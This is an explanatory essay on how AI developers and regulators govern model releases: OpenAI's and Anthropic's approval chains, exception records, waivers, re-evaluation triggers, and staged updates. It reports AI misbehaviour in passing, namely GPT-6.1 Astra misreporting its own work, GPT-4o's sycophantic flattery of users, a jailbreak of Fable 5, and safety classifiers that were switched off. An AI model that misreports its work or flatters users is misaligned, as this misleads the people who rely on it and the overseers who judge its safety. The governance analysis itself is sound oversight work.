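OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its recommendation. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. Leadership might therefore not reappoint a member who keeps recommending delay.

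If the group finds a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagrees, the company has to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive material. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. If a major release goes ahead, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons, but not to disclose that its advisers opposed the release.

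The committee's powers have grown since 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the corporation. According to the terms published by the state's official news service, Delaware News (2025), the committee can require extra protections or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

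The committee can be stricter than the thresholds but cannot excuse a model that fails them, which is sensible. But there is a gap, because leadership doesn't need the committee's consent to accept a risk that the advisers would not. OpenAI does not commit to sending the committee every such decision, so the committee has to notice the decision itself and intervene.

The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the nonprofit suggests. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reported that when the restructuring took effect, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the committee's power to halt releases. But Hedley thought the overlap significantly weakened the nonprofit's other main power, to hire and fire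 the company's directors. The nonprofit's directors would mostly have been deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer framework makes no exception for releasing a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. The company must add protections until the risk is low enough, or withhold the model. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

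This rules out exceptions for excessive risk, but the same executives judge whether the risk is excessive, so one who wants to release a model can conclude that its risk is acceptable without asking for an exception. The duty to name the conditions that would defeat the justification helps, because later reviewers can check whether those conditions have occurred. For example, if the company wrote that its argument depended on attackers lacking a certain tool, the decision should be reopened when that tool is released.

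An OpenAI employee who thinks the company has broken the Preparedness Framework can report it under the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and correcting any breach it confirms. But a reporting channel is useful only to people who know the rules. In spring 2025, a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

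### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on 18 August.

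Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, and TNW notes that this division of the work is not in dispute. The accounts differ only on whether the result is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI that improves itself. It is fair to say that OpenAI reorganised the preparedness work and that Scandinaro no longer leads all of it, but not that the company stopped doing it.

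TNW raised concerns that no single team now had all the information, and that the people judging a model would work in the teams releasing it. It also presented the opposing argument that a central risk team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists working beside the engineers see problems sooner. Neither arrangement changes who decides. The reports concern the staff who produce evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, and they do not claim that OpenAI abolished the group.

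TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or leave others to discover it. The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra six weeks later was a fairly good result, since OpenAI announced it and Jain explained it in public. But Jain now answers for the evidence in every major risk area, so if Jain and the chief executive agreed on a bad exception, there might be nobody at their level with both the knowledge and the standing to disagree.

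### How a dispute moves up at Anthropic

One Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to report their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment.

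| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends | Staff, who write reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overturn the decision | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The board, through its ordinary authority over executives |
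| Approves changes to the policy | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Receives staff reports of breaches | The company's Raising Concerns process | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a director if the report concerns the officer |

Anthropic's staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised in its policy to protect them from retaliation. The separate route for complaints about the officer is important because this officer also interprets the policy and approves releases, and would otherwise be investigating his or her own decisions.

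Requiring a second signature adds safety only if the second signer would sometimes refuse when the first agrees. Suppose each of two executives would approve 30 per cent of bad exceptions. If they judge independently, 9 per cent of them get both signatures, but if the second always follows the first, 30 per cent do. If the second signer is an officer who works for the chief executive and owns shares in the company, the figure is probably somewhere in between.

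The Trust is further from the commercial pressure because its members hold no shares. Under version 2.2, however, it could be told about a release and consulted about a rule change but could not veto either. Version 3 gives it a veto over arguments from marginal risk, where the temptation to lower the standard is strong. Anthropic still does not generally require an outsider to agree to an exception.

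### Weaker safeguards because a competitor has none

A developer can end up below its usual standard without anyone granting an exception, if the policy contains a clause that lowers the standard. OpenAI's framework has one for competition. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that ability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

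- the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned only the first condition, which limits the exception most. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a careless competitor's stop 50. The third condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60. That might make little difference if every attacker already used the competitor's model. But if that model were harder to obtain or worse at the task, attackers would have a reason to come to OpenAI, where 40 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one.

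The requirement to tell the public is the best part of the clause, because it lets outsiders challenge the claim that overall risk would not rise. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. But under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's carelessness can therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI formally reducing its requirements, in which case it does not have to tell the public. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is stronger in this respect, because relying on that kind of reasoning triggers the extra approval.

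### Interim measures

Sometimes a model is ready before the safeguards it needs. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the required ones but were quicker to put in place. For example, the company might block a whole class of answers or send certain questions to a weaker model. If these measures give equal assurance, they can substitute for the required safeguards without reducing safety, though the model becomes somewhat less useful.

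OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026 is a documented case similar to an exception, though the company did not use that term. The pause was probably safer than continuing unchanged, but nobody could check whether the temporary protections gave equal assurance because there was no safeguard standard for Critical models.

Interim measures also tend to outlast the emergency, so people who accepted a temporary control for a month can end up relying on it for a year. If the control has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any week, the chance that it fails at least once is about 4 per cent over four weeks and about 41 per cent over a year.

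### Amending the rule shortly before a release

A company can also change the rule so that the model passes. Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later, with ASL-3 protections. The amendment narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required the company to be able to prevent theft of the model's weights by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

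Anthropic met the revised standard, so by the definition used here it did not make an exception. The change may also have been justified, because it is very hard to stop a trusted engineer from copying something they need for work, and ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. The board approved the amendment and the company listed it in its public change log, which is more than some developers have done.

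The timing is still a serious problem. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier wording, and a rule fixed in advance should make that clear. A company could solve this by applying a loosened rule only to later models. If it could not wait, it could assess the current model against both versions of the rule and record an exception to the old one. The release and the reasoning would be the same, but readers would also see how much the standard had changed.

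OpenAI amends its two frameworks differently. Leadership can change the Preparedness Framework by the same route it uses to approve a release, so the person who wants an exception can change the rule instead. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. If OpenAI amended a rule eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did, it could publish its explanation as late as 22 days after the launch.

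### Shortfalls and bypasses

Some departures come to light only afterwards, as when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and disclosed several. Besides the weak testing techniques already described, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. That seems plausible for the delay, and a sensible policy would not halt a company over it.

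The delay was a breach, not an exception, because nobody had weighed it and decided to accept it. An accidental breach calls for better tracking of deadlines rather than the different approver or stricter test that a bad exception would require. OpenAI has promised to draft and carry out a remediation plan whenever it finds that it has not complied with its obligations under the EU code. Neither company's practice guarantees that the public will hear about a serious breach, since each company investigates itself.

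Bypassing the approval process is worse, because the people responsible for it never get to decide. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that some had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

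Microsoft's correction makes the central fact fairly certain, although it does not show who knew about the tests or whether they harmed anyone. Approval after the event cannot control release, because users have already been exposed to the model. Reviewers who refuse approval at that point must also accuse a partner of breaking the rules. The case also shows that a release rule has to bind everyone who has the model, since OpenAI's own staff could have followed every procedure while its partner ran the test.

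### What an exception record should contain

None of the five routes just described necessarily leaves a clear record of which rule was not met and why someone went ahead. Srivastava's rules require such a record for every exception, with a written rationale, a named approver and an expiry date. The exception must also leave the status of the evidence unchanged. This last requirement prevents a common mistake, in which a manager accepts a risk and, months later, colleagues describe the system as approved and therefore safe.

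Larch's developer faced such a case when its head of product gave access to a security firm whose verification was half finished. Where severe harm is possible, Srivastava's rules bar the product's business owner and the person in charge of evaluating it from acting as approver, so another executive would have to sign. A complete record might look like the following, which adds a compensating safeguard and a condition for withdrawal to Srivastava's requirements for an exception.

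| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larch, security version, configuration of 2 March |
| Rule not met | A firm must pass both the identity check and the business check before it gets access |
| Rationale | Attackers are inside a hospital group's network; the firm it hired has passed only the identity check |
| Evidence status | "This firm is a legitimate security business": unresolved before approval and unresolved after it |
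| Residual risk | No estimate, because the developer has no data on firms admitted before the business check |
| Limits | Five named employees, working only on the hospital group's networks |
| Compensating safeguard | A server outside the model blocks traffic to all other networks |
| Approver | Head of safety, at the request of the head of product |
| Expiry | 14 days after approval, or when the business check ends, if that is sooner |
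| Withdrawal | At once if the firm tries to reach another network, a document proves false or the hospital group withdraws permission |

The compensating safeguard needs evidence of its own. If testers force 60 attempts to reach other networks and the server blocks them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 5 per cent. Srivastava also grades evidence by how independent its source is, from the team that built the system up to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. For severe harms, tests by the builders alone are not enough, so a separate team should run at least some of the 60 tests.

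Even if the block worked perfectly, a dishonest firm could still damage the hospital group it claims to be helping, so the developer cannot honestly enter a residual risk of zero. Srivastava allows either an upper bound or a statement that there is no estimate, and does not let anyone record an accepted risk as a reduced one. The head of safety may still reasonably approve the request, since the hospital group itself hired the firm and the attackers are already inside. Someone reading the file a month later can see why the request was approved.

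The access should end automatically on the expiry date. If a person has to switch it off, it will continue until someone remembers and has time to do it. Renewal should require something new, such as the result of the business check, because otherwise approvers will only repeat the first decision with less scrutiny.

### Waivers in government and banking

The chief AI officer of an American federal agency may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular *high-impact* AI system that the agency uses. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the minimum practices in Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. They include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

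To waive a practice, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The officer can revoke a waiver. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

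AI developers could borrow the closed list of reasons, so that a launch date or a competitor's announcement would not justify a waiver, however urgent it seemed. The second reason is looser, because an agency can describe many operations as critical. The chief AI officer, who approves waivers, is also not well separated from the pressure to grant them, because the memorandum makes the same officer responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI.

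Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on mathematical models for lending, trading and similar decisions. The regulators expected people independent of a model's developers to validate it, and expected banks to give such control staff the authority to restrict its use. The control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, but the regulators expected other controls on that power, such as a timetable for finishing the validation and limits on how the bank used the model in the meantime.

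At the bank, the people who check models can restrict them and decide whether an unfinished check can wait, whereas their counterparts at OpenAI advise an executive who also answers for the company's revenue. A bank manager who wants an exception must therefore get it from someone whose job is to find faults, although control staff still work for the bank and senior managers can pressure them.

According to Srivastava, guidance that several agencies issued jointly in April 2026 replaced SR 11-7, and one of its footnotes excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance therefore applies to a statistical model that a bank uses to set credit limits, but not to a language-model agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. Other laws still cover what the agent does to customers, and a bank may choose to hold it to the same standards. But the excluded systems are the ones whose behaviour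 is hardest to predict, and a bank has to write its own rules on exceptions for them, much as an AI developer does.

### When exceptions become the rule

There are strong reasons to allow exceptions. Nobody writing a policy can foresee every case, and a rule applied without judgement will sometimes do harm, as it would if Larch's developer refused to help a hospital group under attack. Rules without exceptions also encourage misreporting. If admitting that a check is incomplete would stop the project, staff will be tempted to call the check complete, which is close to the problem Anthropic described with its old thresholds.

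Some requests that seem to need an exception only need a quicker decision. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, and lets the Safety Advisory Group review a report urgently. A developer could handle an urgent request for access just as quickly while still requiring all the usual evidence. However, working at that speed routinely has drawbacks. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automated tests can save time, but trials with human experts cannot be shortened in the same way.

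Granting exceptions is dangerous as a habit because most will end without harm. If each one carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident, a developer that grants 20 has about an 82 per cent chance of no incident, and its staff may conclude that the rule was too cautious. Yet 20 clean cases are consistent with an incident rate as high as about 14 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a developer that granted 50 exceptions a year would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one serious incident each year. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

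Counting exceptions is the simplest defence against their overuse. If a developer makes 40 releases in a year and 12 of them need an exception to the same rule, either the rule is badly written or people have stopped taking it seriously. The developer should then change the rule openly or enforce it. A policy could, for instance, require the board to review any rule after its third exception in a year. Publishing the count, with commercial details removed, would let outsiders compare it from year to year.

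The limits should also depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A 14-day exception for a hosted model is tolerable because the developer can switch the model off when the exception expires. The developer should never grant an exception for publishing a dangerous model's weights, since it cannot recall them. If a hosted model poses severe risks, someone outside the product's chain of command should review the proposed exception and have the power to refuse it, and the board's safety committee should be told before the release.

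## Does an approval still hold after the model is updated?

An exception should have a written end date. An ordinary approval often ends sooner, because developers retrain models, rewrite prompts, connect new tools and replace classifiers, sometimes several times a month. After each change, the old test results describe a system that is no longer in use. Repeating every test would cost too much, so a developer has to decide which changes require retesting.

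### What a version pin must record

A *version pin* is a record of the exact model and configuration to which evidence or an approval applies. A product's name is a poor pin because the model behind it can change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. That change would have broken a customer's product if it ran the code directly, though the model had not necessarily become worse at programming. OpenAI sells dated versions that stay fixed until it retires them, and a customer who wants an approval to last should use one.

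Keeping the model's weights fixed is not enough to keep an approval valid. Srivastava fixes ten components: the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources (the documents a system can look up), memory, workflow, data, control settings and monitoring settings. Each evidence record also states the test conditions, the date, the owner and when someone must review it.

A change to a model's instructions, tools or guardrails can matter as much as new weights. In Bousetouane's experiment, improving all three removed nearly all of the strongest model's failures without changing its weights. New tools can also make the same mistake more harmful, as when an agent that could only answer questions about refunds can now issue them.

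A version pin should also list the safeguards that run on each route into the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. An approval of the model with its classifiers on would not have covered those chats, whatever the model's version.

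The policy in force when the gap opened required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, so the first re-approval could have come after the gap had closed. Srivastava suggests retesting controls every month for the most serious risks. Monthly tests would have found the gap much sooner, but only if the testers had sent some requests through the contractors' route.

New safeguards also need fresh evidence, even though they are meant to make the system safer. The classifier that Anthropic trained before restoring Fable 5 blocked the reported jailbreak but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work. A customer who had approved Fable 5 as a programming assistant in its first three days would have had good reason to test it again.

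### When a change requires a new test

A *re-evaluation trigger* is a stated change or amount of time after which a developer must test a model again. Some policies define the trigger with numbers, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did, while others use words such as "materially" or "substantially".

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements, since the last full test | Test the model fully against the thresholds |
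| Anthropic, version 3.3 | Developments in one model's risks between Risk Reports | Update its account of that model |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the risk have been materially undermined | Assess the risk again and update the model report as appropriate |
| European code of practice | The same, plus a six-monthly update for the most capable models | Finish the assessment and report before releasing a deliberate change that requires them |
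| California's SB-53 | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified one | Publish a transparency report no later than the release |

Anthropic's original 2023 policy combined its compute trigger with a safety buffer. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests so that a model would fail while its effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model passed at effective compute $C$, a dangerous successor would need at least $6C$. The next test would take place by $4C$, leaving a 1.5-fold margin. The arithmetic is sound but depends on predicting how ability grows with compute, and Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

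Version 2.2 measured growth in effective compute from the last full test instead of the previous release, so small updates could add up to a trigger. If each update increases effective compute by 30 per cent, five updates multiply it by about 3.7 and a sixth brings the total to about 4.8, which passes the fourfold trigger for a full test. When a model was only just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also require the next test before a fourfold gain.

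Anthropic counted other improvements, such as better prompting, in calendar time because it had no metric for them. It also left a margin for changes by others, since a customer might modify a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or a thief might improve a stolen copy.

Under version 3, the regular assessments are the Risk Reports. If a model is released just after one report, the next could be months away, so the policy also provides for updates on individual models between reports. Anthropic refined this provision in version 3.3, but its summary of the amendment gives no amount of compute or deadline that would trigger an update. A fourth amendment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), replaced version 3.3 on 8 July.

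OpenAI's examples of what can undermine the grounds for an approval include further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to see whether the model needs a new report or more safeguards, but it does not promise to run them every time.

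The European code exempts unchanged models from its six-monthly update only if their capabilities, propensities (what they tend to do) and affordances (including their tools and access) are all unchanged. This is stricter than OpenAI's exemption, which mentions only capabilities. A model that became more deceptive but not more capable would not qualify for the code's exemption but might qualify for OpenAI's. Even then, OpenAI's general duty to respond when its grounds are undermined could still apply.

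A model counts as similarly safe if it passes a comparison with a *safe reference model* for each risk separately. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk. This approach spares regulators many near-identical reports. It works well if the reference model stays the same, but if each newly accepted model becomes the next reference, the minor differences can add up.

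California's law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for California, never uses the phrase. Its closest provision is for lighter tests when a model is updated or its risks may have changed. Outsiders therefore cannot easily predict which updates would lead to a new report.

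### What a new model does to an old approval

Srivastava's evidence register is intended to limit retesting to what a change has affected. Each entry lists the components a piece of evidence depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. Someone then classifies each change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while a major change to a peripheral component only requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds.

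The invented refund agent has four such records. Changing its model affects them as follows.

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Minor update | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts at over-limit refunds | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Forced attempts to see other customers' data | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
| Drill on the speed of detection | None | No effect | No effect |

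After a major change, the claim that the server blocks over-limit refunds becomes unresolved again. Using Srivastava's two-sided interval, testers would need at least 36 forced attempts without a completed refund to support it again at the 10 per cent limit. The claim about customers' data stays supported until a stated retest deadline, but in the meantime the company may not use it to justify giving the agent more authority, such as by expanding the pilot from 5 per cent of tickets to 20 per cent.

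The register notifies the person with authority that a review is due, and that person decides what happens to the approval. In this example, however, the approval has a stricter condition that makes it invalid after any change in the model's version. A minor update would therefore end the pilot's authorisation even if all the claims were still supported. The company would do better to keep the old model running while it tests the new one, and switch after someone has signed a new approval.

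Approvals also lapse with time. An approval must end by the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the highest-priority risks and a year for the lowest, but these periods are illustrative defaults, not based on data.

The results depend heavily on which dependencies people declare. For example, the server's refund check is supposed to work whatever the model writes, so an engineer might reasonably call the model peripheral to that evidence. A major model change would then require only a review, not a repeat of the attack. Srivastava chose the declarations to reproduce a table in an earlier specification, so the example shows that the rules can be applied consistently but provides no evidence that real teams would declare dependencies correctly. The register does protect against omitted declarations, because a record with no declared dependencies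 needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

### Ten small updates

Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model the accumulation of many small changes, and advises organisations to set their own limit on it. The gap is serious. Suppose attackers succeed against a model in 2 per cent of attempts, and each update raises that rate by 3 per cent of its current value. After ten updates, the rate has risen by a factor of

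$$1.03^{10} \approx 1.34,$$

or 34 per cent, to about 2.7 per cent. If the developer retests only when the rate has risen by more than 10 per cent since the previous version, it will never retest. If it compares each version with the one it originally approved, the fourth update will trigger a retest, because $1.03^4$ is about 1.13.

A fixed baseline also makes the drift much easier to detect. A developer would need about 870,000 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 2 per cent to 2.06 per cent in a single update, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the whole rise from 2 per cent to 2.7 per cent would take about 7,600 attempts on each version. A developer that compares only neighbouring versions may therefore truthfully report after each of ten updates that it found no significant change.

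Comparison with the previous version still helps identify which update caused a problem. It also needs less preparation, because the previous version is usually still running. To use a fixed baseline, the developer has to preserve the original model and its configuration, and run the same tests on the original and the updated model. Those tests can also become useless after a few years if every new model gets full marks or was trained on the answers.

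It makes sense to compare an updated model with the previous version to diagnose changes, and with the approved version to decide whether the approval still holds. A full new approval can set a new baseline, but small increases in risk can still add up across approvals, though more slowly. If each of three approvals allows attackers' success rate to rise 10 per cent above the last baseline, the rate can rise 33 per cent in total. The developer therefore also needs a fixed maximum, such as a 2.5 per cent success rate, that new approvals cannot raise.

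### Installing an update in stages

A developer can also make updates safer by controlling how they enter service. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate software module, and a new version has to pass through seven stages:

1. The system registers the new version without activating it.
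2. It checks whether the existing planner can still call the module, whether current rules still cover everything the module may do, whether its behaviour has changed for the worse, and whether the system could recover if it failed.
3. It tests the module in a sandbox, with noise, delays and missing tools.
4. In *shadow deployment*, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one controls the robot.
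5. The system activates the new version, fully or under conditions that depend on where the robot works.
6. It monitors the new version for drift.
7. It restores the old version if necessary and keeps a record of what happened.

The researchers compared this process with never upgrading and with installing every new version immediately. Some of the new versions had deliberate faults, such as requiring wider permissions or disabling a safe stop.

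| Final round | No upgrades | Immediate installation | Staged installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Immediate installation raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points over the unchanged system, while staged installation raised it by only 1.9 points, about a quarter as much. These figures do not support Qin and colleagues' further claim that staged installation keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, though, because the results varied widely between runs.

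The initial checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and let all 18 good ones through. In a later experiment, the pipeline stopped every faulty version but seems to have rejected 54 to 64 per cent of good ones, depending on how strict the setting was. The paper calls this a false-accept rate, but no faulty version got through, and the paper's explanation fits only a false-rejection rate. A developer that rejected more than half of its useful updates would soon be under pressure to loosen the checks.

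Of the regressions found before activation, 40 per cent were found in shadow deployment after the sandbox had missed them. One type, in which a module kept retrying an action under live timing, never appeared in the sandbox. Rollback restored a safe, working system in about 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers calculated that this rate would fall to 58 per cent without the advance check on recovery. They based that figure on recorded runs and did not repeat the experiment, but a drop is plausible. Before releasing an update, a developer should find out whether it can be reversed.

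These rates should not be applied to language models. The experiments were run in simulation, with faults the researchers designed themselves, and the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in its abstract but five in its description of the set-up. Shadow deployment can in principle be used with language models, since a new model can answer real requests while users see only the old model's answers. But users can't reply to answers they don't see, so this test reveals little about how a conversation with the new model would develop.

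### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI described how this version got through its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

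The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A register that assessed each change separately could have missed this too, because the harm seems to have come from combining them.

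Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who tried the model felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it.

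The company chose to trust the favourable A/B results over the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used to train the update. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on those ratings whether or not its answers were good. The testers' impressions were vague but independent of the training signal.

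OpenAI monitored the model for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could roll back the model because it hosted the model and still had the old version, but the rollback could not undo the effects of any advice people had already acted on.

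The company then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem came from indirect measures or testers' impressions. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, which it had not done for this update.

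This commitment may be the closest thing to a published basis for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work. The commitment set no level of deception that would block a release, but it made clear that a good score elsewhere need not outweigh a warning about behaviour. The GPT-4o case is strong evidence for such a rule.

### Which versions count as new?

Eleven days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so would not get one. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was not more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time.

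That is a reasonable argument about the most extreme risks. If OpenAI had already tested a stronger model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker one was unlikely to cross a new capability threshold. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so customers could not rely on its published results when GPT-4.1 appeared. The comparison with o3 also covers only capability. A weaker model can be easier to manipulate or more likely to mislead its users, and a system card normally reports on those risks too.

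GPT-4.1 was also a large change for customers moving from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, compared with 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o. A company that had approved GPT-4o as a programming assistant would have needed new evidence for GPT-4.1, regardless of how it compared with frontier models.

The two April releases show that names are a poor guide to which versions need a new assessment. GPT-4.1 had a new name and no system card, while the GPT-4o update kept its old name but changed the model's behaviour so much that OpenAI rolled it back. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the day after GPT-4.1's release is a better guide, because it covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. It also covers incremental updates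 with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. A developer can discover an unexpected gain only by testing, so it has to run at least a short set of tests before deciding that an update is too minor to assess.

California's law would now treat a case like GPT-4.1 differently. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer above that threshold could not avoid reporting on a new model by arguing that another model is more intelligent. The law would require no report from a developer below the threshold, even if the new model behaved worse than its predecessor.

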